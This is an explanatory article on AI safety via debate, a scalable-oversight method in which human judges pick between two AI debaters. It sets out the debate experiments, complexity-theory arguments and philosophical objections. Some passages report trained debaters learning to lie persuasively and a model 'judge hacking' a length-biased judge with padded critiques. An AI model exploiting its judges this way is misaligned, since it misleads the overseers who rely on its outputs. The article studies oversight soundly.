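# Can people judge arguments better than they can judge answers? The assumption behind AI safety via debate

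## Debate between AI systems and the judge's task

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a person who knows less than either of them reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the developer trains the systems to win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It assumes that a person who could neither work out the answer nor check one they were given can still tell which of two arguments about it is better. It also assumes that the better argument usually supports the true answer.

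### Why developers want verdicts on work that people cannot check

Much of a language model's behaviour comes from training on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses. The developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, then trains the language model to write responses that the second model scores highly. This works as long as people can tell which response is better. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Those judges will reward code that looks right. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), RLHF trains models merely to sound truthful if annotators cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones.

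Developers can sometimes train a model without human judgement. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can compare the model's answer with it and assign the reward. But *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists many tasks with no answer key, such as summarising very long documents, doing open-ended research and making trade-offs between competing values. Human judgement is also systematically wrong on some of these tasks, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI safety research is full of such tasks. For instance, somebody has to decide how much a set of indirect tests reveals about whether the next model is safe to release.

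Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train a model for such work. One is to train it on easier tasks and rely on the good behaviour carrying over to the hard ones. The other, called scalable oversight, is to improve the human signal on the hard tasks, and debate is one version of it. They also explain why a biased signal does more harm than a noisy one. Training for human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones that reviewers miss.

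### How the game runs

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, and might be told to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum. The developer has a model play against a copy of itself many times, and reinforcement learning shifts it towards whatever won. To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the verdicts and letting it judge most of the games. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the model's opening answer.

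The debaters choose which answers to defend and may choose the same one, so the rules don't force either of them to lie. In experiments, though, researchers usually assign one debater a true answer and the other a false one, because they need to know which side is honest. A debater can win by exposing a single flaw and may ignore the opponent's other points, unlike in school debating.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans his way. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater resigns, seeing no further statement that would change the judge's mind. The judge's certainty is no reason to stop, because the judge might have been sure of Bali after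 the second statement, having forgotten about the passport, and sure of Alaska after the third, having never heard of the expedited service.

The full case for Bali is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and this debate follows one path through it, without covering the beaches, the February temperatures or the air fares. If Alice had answered "Bali" by switching to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The hope is that when two strong opponents each look for the most damaging line, the path they take is evidence about the rest of the tree. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is probably stronger by watching one game and counting the score at the end, without understanding the moves. Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, in which a judge with limited computing power can settle much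 harder problems by refereeing a debate than by working alone. OpenAI, where the proposal originated, described the intended end point as a claim simple enough for a person to judge directly.

In the holiday case, the judge has to rank two destinations and understand that a missing passport rules one of them out. The judge does not check that expedited service takes two weeks. Alice's silence supports that claim, because if it were false she would have said so, and the judge would have seen that she was right. The method therefore depends on what Irving and colleagues call its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A refutation has to exist and the opponent has to find it, but as Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues point out in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. *An alignment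 safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the argument a developer would need in order to call a debate-trained system safe, lists this dependence among its key assumptions as "good human input": across the questions that people have to judge, their verdicts must reward correct answers reliably enough.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that debate works may mean any of these:

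(a) Judges are more accurate after a debate than before it.

(b) Skill at judging arguments carries over to fields the judge does not know.

(c) Under optimal play, where each side uses the strategy most likely to win over this particular judge, the honest side wins.

The claim that people judge answers more accurately after a debate than before it is the easiest to test, and there is evidence for it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts about little-known scientific and technological developments, showed them a debate between two copies of a strong AI model, and asked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, though the result may not hold for other debaters or questions.

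Transfer across fields matters because researchers can score judges only on questions with known answers, while developers want to use debate on questions nobody knows the answer to. Irving and Askell conclude in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that judging ability has to generalise before anyone can trust the method. They note that expertise often fails to transfer from one field to another, but conjecture that the ability to evaluate arguments may transfer better.

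Safety depends most directly on the claim about optimal play, because training selects for winning. Irving and Askell frame the experimental question as whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. They warn that an experiment with randomly chosen debaters could easily find that honest debaters win more often, yet miss that more practised debaters would learn to lie successfully.

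A judge's average accuracy can be much higher than their worst-case accuracy. Suppose that a dishonest debater has ten false arguments available on some question, and that the judge, after hearing the honest replies, correctly rejects eight of them. If the debater picks an argument at random, the judge is right 80% of the time, which is a large improvement if the judge would have been right only 50% of the time without debate. If the debater always picks one of the two arguments that fool the judge, the judge is never right. The judge's average accuracy over the ten arguments is therefore 80%, while their worst-case accuracy is 0%. The debater doesn't need to understand the judge to find an argument that works. If it picks at random each time, it has about an 89% chance of finding one within ten tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and reinforcement learning then makes it more likely to use that argument in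 the next game.

Over many questions, an average accuracy of 80% is compatible with a worst case anywhere between zero and 80%. If every question has two lies that fool the judge, the best liar always wins. If the judge's failures all fall on one question in five, where any lie works, a random liar does as well as the best liar. The average alone is therefore a poor guide to the worst case, which also depends on how the failures are spread across questions.

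Trained debaters may also have some influence over which questions the judge faces, a problem that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute discuss in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. A judge may err on only a tiny fraction of ordinary questions. But once the debaters have learned to play well, the questions that decide a debate may not resemble ordinary ones, and the judge could get most of them wrong.

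Something similar has happened with an AI judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained one model to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors rather than by being right is called judge hacking. A cap of up to 150 words on critiques stopped it, and under the cap debate training did better than training a lone solver to win the same judge's approval. People may not favour length as much as that judge did, or at all, but the case shows how quickly a model can learn to exploit such a weakness.

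Practice improves honest debaters too. The judge in the calculation sees through eight of the ten lies when an ordinary opponent refutes them, and a better opponent might expose the other two. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, where people debated questions about short stories, 46% of the judges' mistakes came in debates where the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Stronger honest debaters would presumably win some of those. The researchers add that dishonest debaters would improve as well, and that there may be strong dishonest strategies their debaters never found. Which side gains more from practice is still an open empirical question, and the before-and-after comparison can't settle it.

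### Lacking the facts and lacking the training

A judge may be unable to answer a question because of an information gap or an expertise gap. With an information gap, the judge lacks a text or a fact that the debaters have, but could understand it if shown. The passport is an example, since anyone can follow the point once somebody makes it. With an expertise gap, the judge lacks the concepts or training needed to assess the material, even with full access to it. Irving and Askell mention the question of whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice. A layperson would struggle to answer that even with the complete patient file.

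Experimenters have mostly studied the information gap, for a practical reason. Debate is meant for AI systems that think better than their judges, but in 2018 no such systems existed for most tasks, so Irving and colleagues proposed giving debaters an advantage in knowledge instead, by letting them see something that the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues gave debaters a science-fiction story and let the judge see only the short passages that the debaters quoted. They acknowledge that this is a limited notion of expertise, and that it is unclear how their result extends to differences in reasoning skill. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no hidden text and relied on the gap between a strong model and a lay reader.

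This distinction matters for the assumption that people can judge arguments better than answers. A judge with an information gap has all the skills needed to weigh the arguments and lacks only material, at least some of which the debaters can supply by quoting it. Quotations can't give a judge an understanding of a field such as tort law.

### How experiments keep score

Most studies compare debate with consultancy, a condition that Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single consultant argues for an answer that is correct half the time. The judge can ask questions, but nobody argues for the other side. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of RLHF, in which the judge hears from one persuasive source and has no particular reason to trust it. A judge who believed every consultant would score 50%.

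Four accuracy figures recur in what follows. Unaided accuracy is how often judges pick the right answer before they hear any argument. Then come accuracy after consultancy and accuracy after debate. The expert ceiling is the accuracy of someone who does not have the judge's handicap, for instance a reader with the full text. Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), call the unaided judge "naive" and the one at the ceiling "expert"; with their stronger judges debate reached 75.6%, against 92.5% for the expert. To compare studies with different floors and ceilings, one can compute the share of the gap closed:

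share of the gap closed = (debate − unaided) / (ceiling − unaided)

Judges in Michael and colleagues' study started at close to 50% accuracy because they could hardly guess facts about an unfamiliar story. They reached 74% after consultancy and 84% after debate, and the researchers put the ceiling at about 92.5%. Debate therefore closed 80% of the gap between starting accuracy and the ceiling, or (84 − 50) / (92.5 − 50), while consultancy closed 56%.

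The share can mislead when the gap is small. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report a "performance gap recovered" of 45%, which sounds like a lot. The formula has the same shape, but the quantity is the accuracy of the trained problem-solver and not that of the judge, and the solver went from 72.6% to 74.7% where training on known answers reached 77.3%. That is a gain of two percentage points. (The researchers themselves set more store by the fact that accuracy stayed up as training continued.)

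The baseline also matters when interpreting the gain. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false belief about the topic, and unaided accuracy in the debate group was below chance. A judge who merely stopped trusting that belief and guessed at random would have gained almost nine of the sixteen points.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used AI models as judges and found that debate beat consultancy on every task. On tasks where no text was hidden from the judge, though, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer directly. Consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time by design, so a study that doesn't also measure how well the judge does alone can make debate look more useful than it is.

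All of these figures measure judges' verdicts on answers, so they reflect argument quality, meaning how well the reasons support the conclusion, only indirectly. Suppose the honest debater makes the better argument in 90% of debates, and the judge spots the better argument 90% of the time, whoever makes it. The judge then picks the true answer in 82% of debates, 81% by recognising that the honest argument is better and 1% by mistaking a worse honest argument for the better one. A second judge who spots the better argument only 82% of the time gets the same score if the honest debater always argues better.

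In real transcripts, a judge can weigh the arguments on the page correctly and still choose the false answer because the honest debater left out the decisive passage. Judges can also choose the right answer for reasons that have little to do with the argument. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies with GPT-4 as the adviser, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one, perhaps because its clumsy lies gave it away. The judges' instructions also differ between studies. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward true and useful statements and punish exposed lies, whereas Michael and colleagues told theirs to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct.

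One way to study the arguments more directly is to hold the evidence fixed and change only the rhetoric. Liu and colleagues did this with debates about detective stories whose culprits are known. They added a device such as needless jargon sometimes to the side accusing the culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect. If judges favor whichever side uses the jargon, they are responding to something other than the truth, even if their overall accuracy looks respectable.

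## The case that people can judge arguments on questions they cannot answer

Following a solution is usually easier than finding one. Someone stuck on a crossword clue often recognises the answer as soon as a friend says it. Irving and colleagues extend this idea in steps. People who can't perform a task, such as steering a robot through a backflip, can often still judge whether the robot did it well. If they can't because the flaw is too subtle, a second system can point it out. If they can't tell whether the alleged flaw is real, the first system can explain what is wrong with the allegation. The exchange continues until it reaches a question a person can decide.

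The proposal's central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a liar should lose to a strong opponent, and two well-trained debaters should both end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues regard the claim as empirical. Much of their hope for it comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time and memory they take to solve.

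### How a weak checker can referee a hard dispute

In the analogy, a computer program takes the place of the human judge. The program must run in polynomial time, which means its running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The questions the program can settle depend on how many moves the debaters get.

With no debaters, the program has to answer alone, and the questions it can settle make up the class P. With one debater, it only has to check the evidence the debater supplies. In the satisfiability problem, for example, the program is given a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates and must decide whether any setting of the inputs makes the output true. A circuit with 100 inputs has about 10³⁰ settings, far too many to try. But if the debater supplies a setting that works, the program can confirm it by running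 the circuit once. Questions like this, where a correct "yes" has a short proof, form the class NP. In symbols, the answer to a question q is yes if ∃x H(q, x), meaning that the judge H accepts some evidence x for q.

Many questions have no known short proof. To show that a player can force a win from some position in a board game, for example, you would have to list a reply to every defence, then a reply to every defence after that. A second debater makes the list unnecessary. Alice proposes a move x, Bob picks an objection y, and the program checks only that pair. The answer is now yes if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some x survives every possible y. If Alice is right, she can play such an x, and Bob loses whatever he says. If she is wrong, then whatever x she plays, some objection defeats it, and Bob plays that objection. The program doesn't have to search through the objections because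 Bob has already done so and wants to use the best one.

Each further move adds another layer of "there is" or "for all". Irving and colleagues show that if the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate can settle any question in PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time, and most computer scientists believe the class is far larger than NP. The proof takes only two lines because textbooks already explain how to rewrite any PSPACE question as an alternating formula of this kind, and the debate plays the formula out. If each side has ten options at every turn and the debate lasts eight turns, there are a hundred million possible debates, and the judge reads one of them.

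Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers, which also works on a small scale. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. The first count is correct, so Bob challenges the second. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the two. She claims that one is 12 or 13 and the other is 14 or 15. Bob challenges the second claim, so Alice has to say which number is prime. She picks 15, and the judge sees that 15 is three times five.

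The judge has checked four additions and tested one number, without seeing a list of the primes. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ takes a hundred rounds and still ends with a test of a single number. Alice can choose which part of the range to give a false count, but at least one part must have one. If she had given the correct count of six at the start, Bob would have had nothing to challenge.

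The transcript of such a debate doesn't prove the answer. If Bob had carelessly challenged the lower half of the range, where Alice's figure was correct, the judge would have accepted her false total. So the judge must also assume that Bob would have found any challenge that could expose a false answer. A judge who accepts only what the transcript proves can verify only answers to problems in NP.

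The judge needs to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits a judge must inspect. In one of their protocols, Alice writes out the value of every gate in a circuit, Bob names one he says is wrong, and the judge looks up only that gate and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this takes log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. More generally, they prove that whenever debate can settle a question efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

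In the 2018 version of debate, the honest debater may need an exponential number of steps to find the lie. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* describes protocols in which a polynomial number is enough.

### What the analogy assumes about the judge

Irving and colleagues describe these results as analogies only. Unlike any human judge, the program in the theorem is always right about the final position (for example, whether 15 is prime), even though it may be unable to evaluate the debate as a whole. A liar therefore can't steer the debate towards a position that the program misjudges. The theorem doesn't cover a judge who gets a few final positions wrong, and optimal debaters would look for those positions.

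Irving and colleagues tested debate on a small scale with a judge that makes mistakes, an image classifier that had to name a handwritten digit after seeing six of its pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. The researchers then had two search programs take turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The true digit won on 88.9% of the images, even though the program arguing for it had to beat whichever of the nine false digits worked best. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. An imperfect judge can therefore gain a lot from debate, even when the opponent plays close to its best.

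The lies that succeeded clustered on eights and nines, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest debater therefore couldn't point to a gap to prove that something wasn't an 8. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and could change its story during the game, the honest side's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

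In this game neither side could lie about a pixel, and every debate needs some facts that the debaters can't misrepresent. Debating the result of a coin toss that the judge will never see, for example, would be useless.

A harder case is a judge who can check a step but doesn't know what the words in it mean. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in a field of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice says the proof is wrong and names the first mistake. Bob defends that step, and they narrow the dispute until they agree on three premises and disagree on what follows:

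- The free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
- Forgetful functors are unique.
- Left adjoints are unique.
- Therefore the free functor is unique.

A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows from the premises, and can give Bob the win. Alice can't then reject one of the premises, because she has already committed to where the first mistake is.

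This is probably the clearest example of what optimists have in mind. The judge couldn't have assessed the proof or said whether the free functor is unique, but can assess the argument. Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy, though. They ask whether people are good at checking sentences full of unfamiliar words, and whether a debater could slip in a flawed step that looks logical. People may also lose track of a long debate. In theory, a judge only needs to understand three of a hundred statements at a time, but working this way may well lead to more mistakes.

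### Judging as a skill separate from knowledge

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell conjecture that for human judges, "argument evaluation could transfer where expertise does not", which treats the ability to judge as separate from knowledge. A strong judge could follow reasoning they would never have come up with and check whether it is consistent with itself and with facts they can look up. If the judge doesn't know which facts matter, an honest debater could point them out. Irving and Askell also note that experts are not always better judges, since "expert" political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

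They picture debate as an amplifier, which can strengthen either a judge's fairness or a judge's bias. One of their examples builds on a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 résumés, some under names that sounded white and some under names that sounded African American. The name alone changed the chance of a reply. Suppose two AI systems debate whether to interview a candidate. If one argues from the name, directly or by insinuation, the other can point this out, and a judge who dislikes being biased may correct for it. The debate would then have made the judge fairer than they would have been alone. But a judge who is comfortable with the bias would reward the insinuation, and training would then produce debaters who are increasingly good at it.

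This suggests a threshold of ability above which debate would remove a judge's errors and below which it would magnify them. In a 2018 talk, Askell called this the "positive amplification threshold", described it in terms of the judge's rationality and goodness, and said the idea was speculative. Irving and Askell call it only an intuition. A wide range of ability could lie between the two effects, or the threshold could vary so much from question to question that even strong judges fall short on many of them. In the second case, the same person might be above it for arithmetic and below it for questions about crime.

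Irving and Askell left open which side of the threshold people are on. People can reason about almost anything, but with limited ability and many biases, so the two researchers asked for experiments, including on whether better judges can be selected or trained. The complexity results cover a judge that makes no errors, so they do little to show how many errors a judge can make before debate starts to do harm.

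### Two debates in front of lay judges

Irving and Askell also describe two informal debates they and their colleagues held at OpenAI, with experts in theoretical computer science as debaters and laypeople as judges. The better documented one was about how fast a quantum computer can solve the satisfiability problem. There is no proven answer, but both debaters believed that the time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, N. Blue, the honest debater, argued for this. Red, whose job was to lie, claimed that an algorithm could do it in roughly N² steps. For 100 inputs that is 10,000 steps, against about 10¹⁵ for the best method Blue cited. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, but anything else they said could be false.

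A layperson asked questions throughout, beginning with what satisfiability and a quantum computer are, and at one point said, "There's a lot going on here that's over my head." Red eventually sketched an algorithm that starts with every input set to zero and moves gradually towards the setting that solves the problem. Blue replied that the movement would be far too slow. Red said that it would speed up, because each step would multiply the progress made so far. The layperson asked both debaters to show the results of the calculation, but the debate went on without those results.

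The dispute narrowed to one step of Red's algorithm. Each possible state of a quantum computer has a number called an amplitude, whose square is the probability of finding the computer in that state. Let a be the amplitude of the solution. If the starting state has all the remaining probability, its amplitude is √(1 − a²), so that the two squares add up to 1. Red had said that each step subtracts (ε/n) × a from the starting state's amplitude and adds it to the solution's, where ε/n is a small fraction. Blue quoted Wikipedia's statement that the probabilities of all outcomes always sum to 1, and said that Red's step breaks this rule.

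A layperson with a calculator can check this. If a = 0.1 and ε/n = 0.1, the starting state has amplitude √0.99, or about 0.995. Red's step moves 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of amplitude from the starting state to the solution, which leaves about 0.985 on the starting state and 0.11 on the solution. The squares of these amplitudes are probabilities, about 0.970 and 0.012. They add up to 0.982 instead of 1, so no quantum computer could carry out the step.

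(In the printed transcript, Blue's formula for the starting state has a plus sign where Red's rule has a minus. With the plus, the total is 1.022. That is also impossible, but it isn't the operation that Red described, and nobody in the transcript corrects it.)

All the judges, including several who only read the transcript, correctly picked Blue, but they may not have done so by checking the last step. Red's final defence was that the algorithm measures the system after each step and rescales the amplitudes. Blue answered that the contradiction arises before the measurement, and the debate then reached its word limit. To know whether Red's defence works, a judge has to understand some quantum mechanics or take Blue's word for it. The judges also had easier clues, which a better liar might not have given. Red avoided writing down the operation for a long time, and the layperson had already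 told Red that one of the replies was weaker than they would expect from someone with a compelling argument.

In an earlier debate, about whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal, the layperson in the room chose the liar. The question is roughly whether a computer that can toss coins can solve more problems quickly than one that can't. The layperson had misunderstood it but said little during the debate, so the honest debater didn't notice and correct this easy mistake. This is why the judge in the quantum debate could ask questions throughout.

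Irving and Askell say that neither version of the quantum transcript should count as real data, and Askell said in the talk that there was too little evidence to be sure that people update in the right direction. Several people reading the same transcript don't count as separate tests. Still, the debates show what the optimists' claim would look like in practice, and that an honest debater can lose by failing to realise what the judge is thinking.

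### Why people might be better critics than advocates

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that the function of reasoning is to produce arguments that persuade other people and to evaluate the arguments that other people produce. Humans depend heavily on what others tell them and are vulnerable to misinformation, so they benefit from being able to tell a good reason from a bad one. This theory offers a more hopeful reading of the many ways psychologists have found that people reason badly, which seem to count against a method that relies on human judges.

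On this theory, people should be poor at finding fault with their own arguments and much better at finding fault with someone else's. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), Mercier and Sperber call people biased, because they mostly look for reasons that support what they already believe, and lazy, because they don't check whether those reasons are any good. A speaker loses little by being lazy, because if the first argument fails, the listener will object and the speaker can produce a better one, but a lazy listener ends up believing false things.

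In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) had people unknowingly judge their own arguments. They asked 237 people in the United States to solve five short logic problems and write an argument for each answer. The participants then saw the problems again, each with an answer and an argument from "another participant", and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers gave each participant a false account of their own earlier answer and presented their real answer and argument as the other person's. Among those who did not notice, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected 66% of the arguments for wrong answers and 41% of the arguments for right ones, and the share with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%.

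A second experiment, with 174 people, gave almost the same results (69% and 43%). This time the participants first gave a quick intuitive answer, then had to write an argument for it and could change their answer. Few did, and on the problem in question they abandoned right answers about as often as wrong ones (13% and 17%). Reading their own argument as a stranger's helped them more than having to write it, which didn't help.

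The main results leave out the participants who noticed the trick, about half in each experiment. These tended to be the people who had solved the problem. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that some of the others may simply not have been paying much attention. Even the critical readers who remained accepted about a third of the bad arguments. They were also judging arguments against what they took to be their own view. People are more lenient towards conclusions they already share, a tendency psychologists call belief bias, so a judge who leans towards the liar's answer from the start may go easy on the liar.

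A judge has no reason to trust either debater, but the theory suggests that this may not matter much. Mercier and Sperber (2019) note that a mathematical proof from a scoundrel is as convincing to a competent audience as the same proof from an honest person. This applies only to people who can follow the proof. In a preliminary test, people seemed to evaluate equally strong arguments the same way whether they highly trusted or highly distrusted the source.

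Evans (2011) qualifies the theory in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, granting that reasoning may have evolved for argument but holding that people also came to use it for reflection and important decisions. This disagreement matters little for debate, which depends on how well people evaluate arguments today. It matters more that any such skill evolved against human speakers. An AI debater may have practised on a model of its judge in a very large number of games, which no human speaker has done.

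### When one right answer persuades a group

The most striking numbers come from a puzzle Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

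Only about one person in ten solves a standard version of this puzzle alone. Moshman and Geil (1998) gave it to some people individually and to others in groups, and 9% of the individuals and about 75% of the groups solved it. *Reasoning as a social competence* uses this experiment to illustrate how much better groups can reason than individuals. Two other studies found smaller gains, from 9% to 50% and from 20% to 63%.

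Good judging can't explain all of the gain. If 9% of people can solve the puzzle alone, only about 40% of random groups of five or six would include a solver, so the groups could do no better than that even if every solver convinced everyone else. Since 75% of groups succeeded, many must have pieced together an answer that none of their members would have found alone. This shows that discussion can help people find answers, but a debate judge isn't there to help find the answer.

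Other experiments come closer to the judge's position. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave individuals an argument against the answer they had chosen, and many switched to the correct one. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier tracked whether a correct but counterintuitive answer spread through large groups. It did when people could discuss the problem, but it spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. This is perhaps the most direct support for the optimists, because people who failed to recognise a right answer on sight could recognise it once somebody gave them the reasons.

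Debaters are opponents, unlike group members, who usually want the same thing. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* reports a version of the card puzzle in which people with conflicting incentives took part in competitive auctions instead of a friendly discussion. They learned as much as people in ordinary groups. But their learning was driven by both pooled information and feedback from payoffs, and a judge gets no such feedback on a question whose answer nobody knows.

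These results also have a well-known limit. Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, asked when a single member with the right answer can persuade the whole group. They found that "truth wins" when the answer is demonstrable, which requires four conditions. The group must share a system of concepts, such as arithmetic. It must have enough information to reach the answer, which a single equation with two unknowns does not provide. The members who are wrong must be able to recognise the right answer when someone proposes it. The member who is right must have the ability, time and motivation to show them. The less demonstrable an answer is, the more members must favour it at the start for the group to adopt it.

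The card puzzle meets all four conditions. Anyone who chose the 4 can see, within a minute, why the 7 matters. So the group experiments show that people recognise good arguments for answers they failed to find, on problems where they already had everything they needed to check those arguments. The same could be true of an information gap once the debaters have quoted the missing text. With an expertise gap, the first and third conditions are in doubt. Optimists reply that only the last step has to be demonstrable for debate to work, not the whole answer. In the quantum debate, the lay judges could verify that 0.970 and 0.012 don't add up to 1. It is much less certain whether they could also tell that rescaling the amplitudes wouldn't solve Red's problem.

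## The case that judging an argument needs the same knowledge as judging the answer

Sceptics argue that a good argument must have true premises and can't leave out a fact that would overturn its conclusion. Suppose a debater argues that a drug will save lives after heart attacks, because irregular heartbeats often precede a second, fatal attack and the drug suppresses irregular heartbeats. A layperson can follow this argument but doesn't know whether its premises are true. Even if they are, the conclusion could be false, for instance if the drug also weakens the heart muscle, which a layperson wouldn't think to ask about.

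In a debate, the opponent can argue that the drug weakens the heart muscle. But the judge needs a cardiologist's knowledge to decide whether that is true and whether the harm outweighs the benefit. Sceptics think a reply mostly gives the judge more material that they can't assess.

The optimists' example of the free functor avoids this problem in two ways. Both debaters accepted the three premises, so the judge only had to check whether the conclusion followed. The argument was also deductive, so no further fact could undo it. If Alice had disputed one of the premises, a judge who didn't know what a functor is couldn't have told who was right. Most arguments about medicine, economics or the safety of an AI system are more like the one about the drug.

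### The orator and the cook

The worry is at least as old as Plato's *Gorgias*. Gorgias, who teaches rhetoric, boasts that in any city an orator would beat a doctor if the two competed before a public meeting for the post of physician. Socrates gets him to agree that some persuasion produces knowledge and some produces belief without knowledge. An orator in a law court produces only belief, because he couldn't teach a crowd such important matters in a short time. Gorgias also concedes that the orator is more convincing than the doctor only to people who know no medicine, and that the orator doesn't need to know any medicine himself as long as he can appear to.

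A supporter of debate has a fairly good answer. The doctor loses because he is the worse speaker, whereas debate matches two equally skilled speakers who know the same things. Rhetoric can also help the side that is right. Gorgias says he often went with his brother, a doctor, to see patients who refused medicine or surgery, and persuaded them to accept treatment when his brother couldn't.

Plato gives an example later in the same dialogue that is harder to answer. Socrates imagines a cook and a doctor arguing in front of children about which of them understands healthy food, and says the doctor would starve. The cook can win without being the better speaker because the food he recommends tastes better. Training both of them equally well in rhetoric wouldn't remove this advantage, because it comes from the answer he is defending. So even when debaters are equally skilled, the outcome depends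 a lot on how much judges' opinion of a conclusion affects their opinion of the argument for it.

### Who decides whether an objection is any good

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that a layperson can rationally believe an expert without having the expert's evidence, by having good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. This is often the best a layperson can do, since they may be unable to carry out the research, judge its merits or even understand it. Hardwig says he could probably understand a study of how the mass media affect voters but couldn't assess it, because he doesn't know the problems with research methods in social science. A person can therefore follow an argument without being able to assess it, and a debate judge has to do both.

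Hardwig argues that a layperson may come up with a devastating objection to an expert's claim, but that only someone with the expert's training can accurately tell whether it is devastating. The expert might concede the objection under cross-examination, but if the expert rejects it, the layperson may have to accept that it is bad even though it still seems good. Debate instead gives the person with the least training the final say on whether an objection succeeds.

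Hardwig recommends deferring to the expert, which doesn't help when two experts disagree. He grants that a layperson who can't find out which expert is better has no rational way to choose between them, and must either suspend belief or choose an answer for nonrational reasons. Debate judges are in this position by design, and they can't suspend belief if the rules require a winner. Hardwig does allow a layperson to discount an expert who is biased or lying, but in the usual experiment the judge already knows that one debater is defending a false answer and has to work out which one.

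Taken strictly, this argument would rule out a lot of judging that seems to go well. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, which took about 50 person-years to prepare the equipment and perhaps another 50 to collect the data. Many of the 99 wouldn't know how a given number in the paper was calculated. Physicists still argue about such papers, and sometimes settle the argument without checking everything, because they have reasons to trust some people's work more than others'. If laypeople could have such reasons too, they might have a better chance of judging well.

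### The novice and the two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, looks for such reasons. He imagines a novice who hears two experts disagree and has to decide which is more credible, without becoming an expert first. Some of the experts' statements are exoteric, meaning that the novice may be able to check whether they are true. The rest are esoteric. These might contain technical words the novice doesn't know, or they might be in plain English but still be impossible for the novice to check, like the claim about the heart muscle.

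Goldman calls a novice's belief directly justified if the novice has good grounds for accepting an expert's premises and for thinking that they support the conclusion. He thinks this is hard to achieve because much of an expert's argument is usually esoteric, and the other expert will often dispute how well the evidence supports the conclusion.

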